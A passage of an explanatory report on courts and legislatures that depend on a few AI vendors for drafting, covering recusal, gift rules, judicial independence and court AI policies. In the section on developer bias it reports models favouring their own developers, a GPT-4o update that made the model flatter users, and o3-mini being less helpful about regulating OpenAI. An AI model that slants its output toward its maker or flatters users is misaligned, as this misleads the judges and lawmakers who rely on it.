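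Ho and Martin argue that an AI company involved in a court case should not be able to revise its litigation strategy based on the judge's prompts, which its opponents cannot see. That information could be worth a lot in settlement talks. Suppose a developer faces a $100 million claim and thinks it has a 50% chance of losing. Ignoring legal costs, it should be willing to settle for up to $50 million. If its lawyers learned that the judge was drafting an opinion largely in the developer's favour, they might cut that estimate to 20% and refuse to pay more than $20 million, while the plaintiffs would still be negotiating as if the chance were 50%.

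For this to happen, the developer would have to keep the prompts, connect them to the judge or the case, and let someone involved in the litigation see them. Contracts and internal access rules are meant to prevent the last step, and a company caught doing this would risk court sanctions and losing its business customers. Ho and Martin give no example of a developer doing this, and there is no documented case of any AI company misusing a judge's or legislator's prompts. However, an outsider would find it hard to detect, because a settlement offer informed by a judge's prompts would look like any other well-timed offer.

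A court with a second vendor could avoid using a party's model in that party's case. In the copyright case, it would have to avoid both OpenAI's models and Microsoft's products. In the slowdown case, a chambers would have to avoid Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and any legal product built on them. That would rule out Learned Hand, which combines models from three of the four defendants. Using several developers also increases the risk to confidentiality, since more companies may receive the court's files.

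### Recusal and gifts

Under 28 U.S.C. § 455, a US federal judge who knows they own even one share in a party generally has to step aside, and the parties cannot waive the conflict. The main exception is for shares held through a mutual fund that the judge does not manage. A judge who owns Microsoft stock therefore ordinarily cannot hear the publishers' case, whatever software the judge's chambers uses.

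Buying a party's product doesn't give a judge a share in the company. Federal judges write in Microsoft Word and search Westlaw, and they hear cases involving Microsoft and Thomson Reuters. The slowdown suit is more awkward because the plaintiffs want to represent paid subscribers nationwide, who could include a judge who pays for ChatGPT. In *In re Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1976), the Fourth Circuit allowed a judge to hear a utility's lawsuit even though he was a customer who might get a small refund. In *Tramonte v. Chrysler* (1998), the Fifth Circuit took a stricter view of judges who belong to a proposed class seeking damages. Neither decision binds a court in California. Lawyers often avoid the problem by excluding the judge and court staff from the class.

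Section 455 also requires judges to withdraw whenever their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". No appeals court appears to have decided whether drafting with a party's AI meets that test. The comparison with Word suggests that it does not, but the comparison is imperfect because an AI model can propose reasons for ruling one way and its developer may hold a record of the judge's thinking. A strict rule could disqualify a large share of judges, since more than 60% of the federal judges who answered the 2025 survey had used an AI tool in their work. It seems more sensible to require judges not to use a party's model in that party's case, and to tell the parties if they already have. A court that depends on that one model would then have to handle the case without AI.

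Judges should also be careful about testing a product at issue in a case. If the judge in the copyright case asked ChatGPT to reproduce a Times article, the answer would be evidence that neither side had introduced. Section 455 disqualifies judges who have personal knowledge of disputed evidentiary facts, and the American Bar Association's ethics committee advised in 2017 against researching the facts of a pending case online. General experience with chatbots is less of a problem and might help a judge understand the experts.

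Gift rules matter when a vendor offers AI free or very cheaply. Federal law bars judges from accepting anything of value from people with business before them, subject to exceptions set by the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body. The American Bar Association's model code, on which most states base their rules, lets judges accept discounts available to everyone on the same terms. A free ChatGPT account fits that exception, but a free premium account offered only to judges does not. The code also lets publishers give judges free "resource materials" for official use, but it is unclear whether that would include software that drafts rulings. Under Anthropic's $1 offer to all three branches, the buyer would have been the institution, not the judge. Rules written for personal gifts are a poor fit for such a deal, in which a court saves thousands of dollars on a litigant's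 product.

### Lawmakers who regulate their suppliers

Members of Congress face a more constant conflict of interest than judges, because they can regulate AI companies at any time and their offices use those companies' products every day. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has proposed stricter laws for technology companies, uses ChatGPT to look up demographic information, the Post reports. Those prompts reveal little, but if her staff used ChatGPT to draft an AI bill, their prompts could show OpenAI, which lobbies on such bills, what provisions she would give up. Members do not withdraw from a vote because they use a company's product, and requiring them to do so would make little sense when most of them may soon use an AI product.

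When the Republican aide put years of texts with reporters into a personal Claude account, they fell under consumer terms rather than a contract negotiated by the House. If he allowed training, Anthropic could keep the texts, with identifying details removed, for up to five years. Changing the setting later would not remove them from any model already trained on them.

AI companies and their leaders also spend money to influence elections. Leading the Future, a network of political groups that opposes strict state regulation of AI, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These are early fundraising figures,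 not totals for what either side spent by November. A member may therefore draft amendments with a company's model while that company, or its president, pays to help defeat the member.

### Do models favour their own developer?

A developer could benefit without anyone reading a prompt if its model favored the company. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cikara and Banaji, 2025) tested for this bias in five studies, with about 20,000 queries to four widely used models. In one type of task, which involved matching positive and negative words with names, the models overwhelmingly paired the positive words with themselves, their own companies and their own chief executives rather than with competitors.

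The preference vanished when the researchers used the models through an API, where the models often did not identify themselves correctly. It returned when the researchers told a model which one it was. When they told a model it was a rival, it favoured the rival. The effect also appeared in more practical tasks, such as evaluating job candidates and proposals for security software.

This suggests that a system prompt could affect a model's bias towards its developer. A chatbot app usually tells the model its name and maker, while a legal software vendor can leave both out. A judge who used the public Claude app in a case against Anthropic might therefore get a memo more slanted in Anthropic's favour than one who used the same model through a court product. But matching words is a very different task from analysing a legal claim, and newer models may not behave the same way. Curl and colleagues'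 single exchange with o3-mini is closer to legislative drafting. The model was less helpful about regulating OpenAI than about regulating Anthropic.

No published study appears to have tested whether models write more favourable bench memos or weaker amendments when their own developer is involved. A court could test the memos by giving a model the same complaint many times, changing only the defendant's name from OpenAI to Anthropic or Google, and having lawyers rate the results with the names hidden. Invented disputes would work best, because a model may recognise the facts of a famous lawsuit even with the name changed.

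## Whether dependence on a vendor compromises independence

Nobody has documented an AI vendor using a drafting tool to steer a ruling or a law. Critics argue that a court or legislature could still lose some of its independence by relying heavily on one vendor, because the vendor would have the power to steer it. Whether they are right depends partly on whether an institution is still independent when a vendor could steer it but doesn't.

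### What independence requires

The United Nations' Basic Principles on the Independence of the Judiciary call for judges to decide cases without improper influence or pressure "from any quarter or for any reason". Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on the subject, applies this standard to AI in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025). To assess a court's independence, the European Court of Human Rights looks at how judges are appointed, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure and whether they appear independent. Since 2009 it has said explicitly that judges also need protection from pressure inside the judiciary, such as orders from a court's president.

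*The concept of 'internal judicial independence' in the case law* (2019) reduces the European court's rulings on internal pressure to a three-part test. A colleague who can exert pressure on a judge violates the judge's independence by trying to influence the judge's decision in a specific case. In Ukraine, for example, a court ordered a largely state-owned company to pay an oil supplier about €19.5 million. After letters from the country's president and prime minister, the court's president told his deputies to review the ruling, and the court reversed it. The European court found that both the politicians and the Ukrainian court's president had violated judicial independence.

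An AI vendor does not fit this test well. Any pressure from it would come from outside the judiciary, and a vendor that updates its model for every customer is not trying to influence a particular case. But the European court does not require proof that pressure worked. In *Daktaras v. Lithuania*, a senior judge asked the supreme court to overturn a ruling that had helped a defendant, then chose the judges who would hear the request. Lithuania pointed to 11 decisions in which judges had rejected such requests. The European court still found a violation, because the defendant had good reason to doubt that his judges were impartial.

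Legislative independence has no comparable test. It usually means that a chamber controls its own deliberation: it sets its rules and agenda, chooses its staff and decides when to vote. The US Constitution, for example, lets each house of Congress determine its own rules. Members can and should respond to outside pressure from voters. *Without Fear or Favour* (Sharp, 2026) describes a case in which leading doctors and academics wrote to an English judge, asking him not to jail a woman who had illegally ended her pregnancy. The appeal court, on which Sharp sat, agreed that the letter was inappropriate, though it reduced the sentence for legal reasons. A letter from the same people to a legislator about abortion law would have been ordinary politics.

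These definitions mostly protect the formal power to decide, which judges and legislators keep when they use a drafting tool, since they still sign the orders and cast the votes. But a vendor can gain practical control over the facts, precedents and arguments that reach them. Satterthwaite thinks it is extremely difficult to separate tools that assist judges from tools that interfere, since a summary that plays down some evidence may lead a judge to disregard it. The Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), which advises the Council of Europe, warns in *Moving forward* (2023) that a tool meant as support may come to make "the de facto decision".

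A judge's independence comes into question when an outsider controls what the judge reads, and the judge cannot readily notice that control or do without the outsider. A bad memo does not by itself make a judge less independent, because a careless clerk can mislead a judge too.

### Sharp's argument

Dame Victoria Sharp was president of the King's Bench Division, and so one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, when she gave her speech in June 2026. She called the danger "system capture". Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

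1. Courts come to depend on a small number of proprietary AI systems.
2. People outside the courts control these systems and can change them without judges noticing.
3. The systems shape the answer before the judge has fully reasoned towards it.
4. A court can therefore lose its practical independence while it still looks independent.

Sharp presented this as a risk and did not say that it had happened. She expected courts to drift into standardising their prompts and summaries, and eventually their decisions. She also thought it would be irresponsible for courts not to use AI. England's Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, had 80,203 open cases at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as in 2019. She objected, however, to governments using AI instead of paying for judges, staff and courtrooms.

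Courts buy AI from a small number of companies, but there is much less evidence that they depend on it. The British government has given judges and Ministry of Justice civil servants a secure version of Microsoft Copilot, according to an official answer in Parallel Parliament's *Courts*. The answer does not cover how many judges draft with it or would struggle without it. Fewer than a quarter of the American federal judges who answered the 2025 survey used any AI tool weekly. As head of civil justice in England and Wales, Sir Geoffrey Vos predicted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026) that AI will enter every aspect of judges' work. If he is right, dependence will become more likely.

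There is good evidence that outsiders can change a system without judges noticing. OpenAI, for example, made GPT-4o more flattering without announcing the update. A court can limit this risk with a contract that requires notice of changes or a fixed version. But some courts have accepted tools they could not inspect. *Designing AI for Courts* (Komoda, 2023) reports that five American states used COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending, although its maker did not reveal the algorithm even to judges. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consider the score at sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings.

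A tool could plausibly shape a judge's answer before the judge has reasoned through the case, since some judges in the Pakistani experiment asked the chatbot to assess the right decision. But nobody has measured how far a draft moves sitting judges. Courts rely on judges to check a tool's output, but Satterthwaite points out that a judge who checks the work by repeating it loses the time the tool was meant to save. A backlog like the Crown Court's therefore gives judges a reason both to use AI and to check it less carefully.

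Sharp's conclusion is possible in principle but speculative for any court that buys from a private vendor. The nearest real example is China, where, Satterthwaite reports, AI tools monitor and evaluate judges' decisions and give judges an incentive to conform to the model's output. But China's ruling party can punish judges who do not conform, and Learned Hand has no such power over a judge in Los Angeles.

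A vendor's power may matter even if the vendor never uses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere with them at will, even someone who treats them kindly. English law protects judges on a similar principle. The Act of Settlement of 1701 let judges serve during good behaviour and moved the power to dismiss them from the Crown to Parliament, which is a stronger protection than asking the Crown not to abuse that power.

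On this view, reliance on a single vendor weakens a court's independence even before anyone abuses that reliance. But the loss is greater when the vendor has more power over the court. A king could end a judge's career, but a vendor can only spoil or withdraw her drafts. The vendor has little power over her if she can write the order herself or switch tools within a week, and far more if the court has cut its research staff and built its work around one product.

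### Clerks, publishers and other people's drafts

Judges and legislators have never written everything themselves, so sceptics can fairly ask why relying on an AI vendor is worse than relying on human drafters. Law clerks have some influence on judges. Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, in *Legal Rasputins?* (2019), estimated that a US Supreme Court justice casts about 4% more conservative votes in a term with the justice's most conservative clerks than in one with the most liberal. But judges choose their clerks and can dismiss them. A clerk's slant also affects only one chambers, and usually only while the clerk works there.

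Legal publishers are a closer comparison, because they are private companies that serve many courts at once. For *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact* (2017), the law librarian Susan Nevelow Mart ran the same 50 searches in six legal databases and compared the top ten results. On average, about 40% of the cases appeared in only one database, and about 7% appeared in all six. Long before chatbots, therefore, a judge's choice of publisher affected which precedents the judge saw, and few people concluded that courts had lost their independence.

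This is a good objection to Sharp's argument. The main reply is that a search returns opinions that other judges wrote, and the reader still has to work out what they mean for the case, while a drafting tool can also supply the interpretation and the conclusion.

Courts have accepted rulings that one of the parties drafted. In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a woman sued a North Carolina city for hiring a man instead of her as recreation director. The trial judge decided in her favour and asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings. The US Supreme Court criticised judges who copy a winner's draft wholesale, but held that findings a judge adopts word for word are still the court's own. It saw no sign that this judge had accepted the draft uncritically. He had set out his main reasons before requesting it, let the city respond to it, and changed much of the text.

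The practice can lead to serious errors without those safeguards. In *Jefferson v. Upton* (2010), the Supreme Court considered a case in which a Georgia judge had asked only the state's lawyers to draft a ruling against a prisoner on death row. The judge did not tell the prisoner and signed the lawyers' text verbatim, although it described evidence from a witness who did not exist. The Court sent the case back to a lower court. The unfounded declarations in Judge Wingate's AI-assisted order were a very similar error.

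An AI draft has the advantage of usually not coming from one side's lawyer. A judge can also reproduce the safeguards in *Anderson* by reaching a decision before asking for a draft and by giving the parties a tentative ruling to challenge at the hearing. These steps help less if the same tool wrote the memo the judge relied on to reach that decision.

Judges can also remain independent while following rules set by others. Sharp describes England's sentencing guidelines, which judges must follow unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. Parliament created the council that writes them, and the council publishes drafts, consults the public and posts the final text. A model that consistently favoured longer prison terms might also influence judges, but its developer would have no duty to explain the choices behind that tendency or consult anyone about them.

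Legislators borrow text on a large scale. In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare state bills with model bills, which interest groups write for lawmakers to copy. They found at least 10,000 bills over an eight-year period that were copied almost entirely from such models, and more than 2,100 of them became law. The New York Times reported in 2013 that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a U.S. House bill on financial derivatives.

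A vendor will usually have less interest in a bill than a lobbyist does. Citigroup had an obvious stake in derivatives rules, while OpenAI presumably does not care how a state defines its fishing season. But readers who know that Citigroup wrote a bill can check it for provisions that benefit Citigroup. If an aide writes an amendment with a chatbot, readers may have no reason to look for the developer's interest, even when the amendment concerns AI regulation.

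| Who drafts | Interest in the result | Can the official replace the drafter? | How far one change reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law clerk | Personal views, which the judge may know | Yes | One chambers |
| Legal publisher | Usually none | Sometimes, though there are few large rivals | Every subscriber |
| Winning party's lawyer | Strong and obvious | Yes, the judge can write the order | One case |
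| Author of a model bill | Strong, sometimes hidden | Yes, a member can refuse the text | Only legislatures that copy the new version |
| AI vendor | Usually none, but strong in a few cases and bills | Depends on the contract and the remaining staff | Potentially every customer at once |

An AI vendor can therefore have both a publisher's reach and a clerk's influence over the reasoning. This combination is new, and it is most worrying where the court or legislature cannot easily replace the vendor.

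### One approved platform or each judge's choice

Judges could limit any one vendor's reach by each choosing their own tool, but Popotas, a former head of unit at the Court of Justice of the European Union, firmly rejects this in *AI and Judicial Independence* (2026). He wants justice authorities to have exclusive control over which AI judges use. If judges chose their own, he argues, two identical cases could end differently because the judges used different software, confidential deliberations could leave the court's secure systems, and nobody would have tested the tools for bias. Judge Neals's intern used ChatGPT without permission, which is an example of the uncontrolled use that worries Popotas.

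A shared platform gives great power to whoever runs it. Popotas wants neither private vendors nor the executive to control judges' tools, yet he lists ministries of justice, which are part of the executive, among the authorities that should control them. Sharp warns that a model the executive buys may reflect the executive's priorities even if nobody acts improperly. A court's own leaders could misuse a platform too. The CCJE fears that data tools could be used to impose efficiency targets on judges and to build a case against those who miss them.

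A Polish case raises the problem of executive control, though with much simpler software. CADE's *Court of Justice of the EU faces landmark question* reports that Poland assigns cases to judges with a random number generator created under the justice minister's supervision. A Warsaw court asked the EU's highest court whether this was compatible with judicial independence. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* describes the issue as what happens when the executive owns the machine and nobody may inspect it. In March 2026 an advocate general, who advises the EU court, said that EU law allows automated assignment if safeguards prevent arbitrary use and undue interference. A ministry that wrote the system prompt for every judge's drafting tool would need at least as much scrutiny, since it could influence the rulings themselves.

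Much of this disagreement disappears if one body, such as a judicial council, tests the tools and approves several for individual judges to choose from. This would keep untested software out of chambers without tying every judge to the same vendor, although a small court system might not be able to afford to test more than one product. The CCJE and Satterthwaite both want judges involved in these decisions, but Satterthwaite says judges must themselves decide whether to adopt any tool that might affect their rulings.

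### Giving reasons and casting votes

Courts have to give reasons for their decisions. The losing party reads them to find grounds for appeal, and a higher court decides whether they are adequate. If a judge reaches a result by instinct and then asks a model to justify it, the opinion may be legally sound but no longer explains why the judge ruled that way. An appeal court would find this hard to detect. Under *Anderson*, copied findings count as the court's own, and the highest court in Chubut told appeal judges to examine a ruling's reasons, not the tools used to produce it.

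A legislature can adopt anyone's text by vote. Members may support the same bill for opposite reasons, and a clause written by Citigroup is as binding as one written by legislative counsel. Using an AI draft therefore does not by itself compromise a legislature's independence.

Dependence on a vendor can do more harm earlier, while members are deciding what to propose, which witnesses to question and how to criticise their opponents. The House's Copilot filter interferes with this work, although aides can still use other chatbots. The danger would be greater in a chamber that had lost so many expert staff that members could find out what a bill did only by asking the model that had drafted it. They could still vote against the bill but would have no independent way to judge whether they should.

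## What court rules on AI require

A court can require its clerks to look up every case an AI tool cites and require the vendor to notify the court before changing the model. Published court rules cover the clerks' duties in much more detail than the vendor's.

Some of the best-known AI rules cover people who file papers in court. In New York, Part 161 has applied to court submissions since June 1, 2026. It lets lawyers use AI without disclosing it but requires them to review the result carefully, according to a notice from the New York State Unified Court System (2026). Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council for England and Wales recommended in October 2026 that people who use AI to prepare witness statements or expert reports should have to tell the court. Such rules may keep false citations out of a brief,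 but they don't cover how a judge's staff use AI afterwards.

### Voluntary guidance for US federal judges

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts sent interim guidance to the federal judiciary on July 31, 2025, about a week after Judges Neals and Wingate withdrew their error-filled orders. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, describes the guidance as voluntary. The judiciary refused to give a reporter a copy, according to FedScoop's *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails*. The public knows what the guidance says mainly from a letter that the office's director, Robert Conrad, sent to the Senate that October.

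According to the Administrative Office's letter, the guidance warns judges against delegating decisions to AI and urges "extreme caution" when they use it on novel legal questions. It recommends that users verify everything AI produces and consider whether to disclose its use and to whom. It encourages each court to consider which tasks its locally approved tools may be used for, and Conrad mentions no national list of permitted tools. The guidance also includes suggestions on buying AI, but Conrad does not say whether they cover model updates, price rises or a vendor's withdrawal.

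No permanent policy appears to have replaced the guidance. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that the judiciary's effort to write formal AI rules has run into concerns about burdens on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. That effort seems to cover litigation, not work in chambers.

Individual judges therefore set most of the rules for their own staff, and many have not written any. In the December 2025 survey, Jaitley and colleagues asked judges about their policy for chambers staff, and 108 answered.

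| Policy for chambers staff | Judges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI permitted, or permitted and encouraged | 36 | 33.3% |
| Formally prohibited | 22 | 20.4% |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 19 | 17.6% |
| No official policy | 26 | 24.1% |
| Nobody works in chambers | 5 | 4.6% |

Sampling error alone means the true share of judges without an official policy could be from about 16% to 32%. Including judges who only discourage AI would raise the survey figure to 41.7%. A third of bankruptcy judges had no official policy, compared with a seventh of district judges.

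A judge without an official policy may still have firm rules. One such judge wrote that staff may not use AI to draft court documents or analyse the law. Unwritten rules are easier to break, however, as happened when Judge Neals's intern used ChatGPT. Training might help, but Thomsen reports in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* that 61.1% of the judges in the study had not been offered any or did not know whether they had. Nearly three-quarters of those who were offered training attended it.

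The judges' comments also suggest that private rules can favour particular vendors. Several judges, including one who had formally prohibited AI for other work, let clerks use it only within Westlaw or Lexis. One judge said this keeps court documents from reaching the public. The precaution is sensible, but it leaves clerks with only two legal publishers' AI and no general-purpose model to check it against.

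### California's mandatory policies

California's rule 10.430 required any state court that did not prohibit generative AI to adopt a policy on it by December 15, 2025, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025). The rule's first draft covered only courts that chose to permit AI. Judge Karnow of San Francisco pointed out that a court could avoid the rule by saying nothing while its staff used AI, so the council's AI task force changed the wording. CalMatters found that most of the state's trial courts had policies by May 2026.

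Each policy must do six things:

- bar staff from entering nonpublic information into public AI systems;
- prohibit using AI to discriminate unlawfully;
- require reasonable steps to check accuracy and correct errors;
- require reasonable steps to remove biased or harmful content;
- require disclosure when AI produces the whole of a work given to the public;
- require users to follow existing laws and ethics rules.

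All six govern the court's own people. Some commenters also wanted provisions on procurement, record-keeping and benchmarking, according to the task force's report in the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025). The task force left these out because the council had not expressly asked for comments on them, but said it was still considering them.

The mandatory policies cover everything court staff do with AI, but they cover judges only outside their "adjudicative role". When judges decide cases, a separate standard, 10.80, applies. It contains similar advice, but says that judges "should" follow it rather than requiring them to.

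Six commenters wanted to ban AI from adjudicative tasks such as writing opinions. The task force replied that the judicial ethics code probably already prohibits judges from having AI decide issues or write their opinions. It also doubted that anyone could draft a workable ban. One proposal would have barred judges from using AI for any task that might affect the substance of a decision, which the task force thought would rule out ordinary research tools and some grammar checkers. That objection to the wording is fair, but it doesn't justify requiring accuracy checks for a judge's newsletter while only recommending them for a judge's ruling.

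The division is especially awkward for the Learned Hand pilot in Los Angeles. A research attorney who uses the tool to prepare a tentative ruling must follow the mandatory policy, while the judge who finishes the ruling is subject only to the advisory standard. The task force acknowledged that work shared between staff attorneys and judges could cause confusion, but it did not define "adjudicative role."

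The confidentiality rule comes closest to regulating vendors. It defines a public AI system as one that lets anyone other than judges or court staff see what the court enters, or use it to train AI. A vendor that wants courts to upload nonpublic files therefore has a reason to promise not to train on them. Read literally, the definition could also bar courts from entering sealed files into many commercial products, because developers can sometimes keep and review flagged prompts, even from business customers. "Court staff" includes the court's contractors, which might cover Learned Hand's employees, but it less clearly covers a developer whose contract is only with the vendor.

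Courts can ask more of a vendor in a contract, but the judges who use the product may have little influence over the contract's terms. Samantha Jessner, who chairs the Los Angeles court's technology advisory committee, told CalMatters that ethical limits keep judges out of contract negotiations. She had learned only recently that the Learned Hand contract could extend beyond civil cases.

### Why Los Angeles and Riverside rarely have to disclose AI

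The Los Angeles and Riverside courts require disclosure only when AI writes an entire document, according to CalMatters. This is the minimum under the state rule, and both courts were free to require more.

California's first draft would have required disclosure whenever AI output made up a "substantial portion" of a work provided to the public. Twelve of the 19 sets of comments included requests to change the disclosure provisions. Some commenters wanted courts to disclose every use, while others wanted disclosure to be optional. Many asked what "substantial" meant, and one asked whether it referred to a percentage of the text or could include a short but important passage.

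The task force decided it was too early to define the term, because courts were still working out how to use AI. It also worried that frequent labels would cause unjustified mistrust. If a staff attorney uses an AI research tool to find a case, then reads the case and cites it correctly, the public learns little about the quality of the work from a label. Some readers might assume that no human was involved. The final rule therefore requires a label only if the work "consists entirely" of AI output.

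The new threshold suits a chatbot on a court's website, but few rulings are likely to meet it. Judges in the Los Angeles pilot have to edit AI drafts, which guards against careless copying. But once a judge has changed a few sentences, the document no longer consists entirely of AI output, so the parties have no right to know that AI was used, even if the tool wrote 95% of it. Under the state's advisory standard, even a judge who changed nothing would only be asked to consider disclosure.

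The label must also identify the AI system, which could help a party suing OpenAI or Anthropic find out whether the judge used the defendant's model. But the parties will almost never see such a label on a ruling. The court could reduce this problem without labelling every document by listing on its website which products it uses and for what kinds of cases.

### New York's approved tools

In October 2025, New York's state courts adopted a stricter interim policy that allows all judges and nonjudicial employees to use only generative AI programs approved by the court system's technology division. The policy covers anything they do on a court-owned device and any court work they do elsewhere.

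The products approved under the New York courts' interim AI policy include Azure AI Services, two versions of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and GitHub Copilot, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. All of these come from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. According to the CADE Project's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use*, the only approved public tool was the free version of ChatGPT, and the policy barred the paid versions. Staff may not give ChatGPT confidential information, which the policy defines to include documents filed with the court.

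The policy also regulates how people use the approved tools. It requires AI training for judges and for staff with computer access, and a thorough review of anything AI produces. They must treat AI as an assistant and never as a substitute for human judgment. The policy does not appear to require judges to tell the parties when they have used AI.

Approval means only that a product is technically safe. The New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) stresses that an approved product may still be unsuitable for a particular task, and that judges and supervisors may forbid their staff to use it. The policy also warns that general-purpose AI is unsuitable for legal research or writing. Yet most of the listed products are general-purpose tools, so a judge would be allowed to use Copilot but advised not to rely on it for a bench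 memo.

The list of approved AI tools makes New York's courts more secure. Unlike ChatGPT's free version on its default settings, Copilot Chat is not trained on users' prompts. The courts tested it for two months with more than 200 judges and employees, most of whom gave positive feedback. The committee that drafted the policy suggested that Copilot Chat might meet all of the courts' generative AI needs, in which case the courts could reconsider keeping ChatGPT on the list.

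Removing ChatGPT would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would leave New York's judges with one company's chatbot. Even with both products, the list offered little variety, since Copilot ran largely on OpenAI's models at the time. A judge who suspected an error in a Copilot summary was not allowed to use Claude or Gemini to check it.

The list identifies approved products by name, not by model version, so Microsoft could replace the model behind Copilot Chat and the product would still be approved. The court system can update its list at any time, and its technology staff may well test new versions. But the committee's account of the policy doesn't mention any requirement for staff to test them or for Microsoft to announce a change.

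California considered and rejected a statewide list of acceptable AI tools and uses. The task force feared that a list would be both too broad and too narrow, because the risk depends on how a court uses a tool, and that a list written into a court rule would soon be out of date. But courts that choose their own tools may still choose the same few vendors. Roughly a dozen of the 51 California courts that answered CalMatters' records requests reported using AI tools, which came from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and Microsoft.

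### Copilot for judges in England and Wales

Judges in England and Wales have been given one company's AI tool, Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Senior judges highlighted its availability when they updated their AI guidance in April 2025, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Courts and Tribunals Judiciary issues refreshed guidance on use of AI*. The guidance, first issued in December 2023 and last updated in October 2025, also applies to clerks and judicial assistants. It makes judges personally responsible for everything produced in their name, tells them not to put private information into public chatbots, and explains where to report accidental disclosures. Judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, so a party may never learn that a judge used Copilot to summarise the evidence.

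In October 2026 Sir Colin Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which also covers how courts choose their tools. The statement is meant to guide senior judges as they work with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice on adopting AI. It is policy, not legislation. It requires that any use of AI safeguard judicial independence, and that AI support judges' decisions without replacing them.

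The statement allows only approved tools, and the judge responsible must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, reports that an approved tool must keep its data in the UK, have business-grade data protection and have web access switched off. These conditions concentrate the market less than a list of brands would, because any company could try to meet them. But the conditions still favour large vendors, which are more likely to have UK data centres.

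Switching off web access prevents a tool from sending case details to outside websites, but the tool may then miss a judgment published last week unless someone uploads it. All three conditions concern security. They would not help a judge learn that Microsoft had changed the model, or help a court that lost access to it.

The English pilots examined how much human checking AI work needs, a question that other courts have mostly left to individual judges. They tested tools on tasks such as summarising documents and building chronologies, and Birss used the lessons in writing the statement. If the judiciary published the results, other courts could judge whether "review every output" is a realistic instruction for someone with a heavy caseload.

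### The European Union, UNESCO and Kerala

Unlike most court rules on AI, the European Union's AI Act places legal duties directly on the companies that supply AI for courts. It treats a system as high-risk if its maker intends it to help judges research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. A product like Learned Hand would probably count as high-risk. These rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2, 2027.

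Once the rules apply, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) will have to manage the system's risks, document how it works, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. The law specifically mentions people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The provider will also have to reassess the system after a "substantial modification", but will usually do so itself. A modest update, like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users, may not count as substantial.

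Courts will also have to keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. If a court uses the system to help make decisions about individuals, it must tell them so. This goes much further than California's rule, because editing the draft would not remove the duty to tell them.

How much of this applies to ordinary drafting depends on the task and on the product's intended purpose. The law exempts some systems that only carry out preparatory tasks, and a vendor might argue that a bench memo is preparatory because the judge makes the decision later. That argument looks weak for a tool that recommends an outcome but stronger for one that builds a timeline. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT specifically for deciding cases, but a court that adopted a general chatbot for that purpose might take on the provider's duties itself, even though it could not see how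 the model was trained.

UNESCO published guidelines for courts on using AI in December 2025. Their 15 principles, which include human oversight, information security and auditability, are addressed to court organisations as well as individual judges. The guidelines are not binding, so their effect depends on whether national courts adopt them.

In India, the High Court of Kerala issued a binding policy for the state's district courts in July 2025. It allows only approved tools and forbids judges from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. It also requires courts to record each use, including the tool and how a person checked its output. Few other court policies require such records. If a shared model turned out to misread a statute, Kerala's courts could use the records to find the affected cases.

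### How the rules address the five main concerns

The table compares these rules on five of the main risks of relying on a vendor's drafting tool. It leaves out UNESCO's guidelines, which impose no duties. "Not addressed" means the rule has no known provision on that risk.

| Rule | Undisclosed model changes | Influence of drafts | Shared errors | Loss of access | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
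| US federal guidance | Not addressed in Conrad's letter | Warns against delegating decisions | Users verify output | Not addressed in Conrad's letter | Recommends protections |
| California | Not addressed | Left mainly to judicial ethics | Users check accuracy | Not addressed | Bars nonpublic data from public systems |
| New York | Not addressed | AI may only assist; supervisors can bar uses | Users review output | Not addressed | Approved tools; no confidential data in ChatGPT |
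| England and Wales | General promise of testing and review | AI may only support judges | Judge verifies output | Not addressed | Approved tools, with UK data storage |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Provider reassesses after substantial changes | Provider designs for human oversight | Provider tests accuracy; courts keep logs | Not addressed | Requires cybersecurity; privacy law applies separately |
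| Kerala | Not addressed | Bars AI from findings and judgments | Records of each use | Not addressed | Approved tools only |

Outside the EU, these rules mostly govern the user. They all require or recommend checking the output, which helps catch invented citations and other errors that a careful reader can find. Checking helps less when 100 judges each compare a draft against the same faulty summary, or when a draft misleads by what it omits. Court rules put pressure on vendors mainly over confidentiality, since a vendor that fails to protect data can lose its place on an approved list.

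Published rules may make courts look less prepared than they are. A court's contract with a vendor can require notice of updates or a period of continued service, and most of these contracts get far less public attention than the rules do. The federal guidance on procurement may also contain advice that Conrad did not describe. But a contract protects only the court that signed it, and a small court may have to accept whatever terms the vendor offers.

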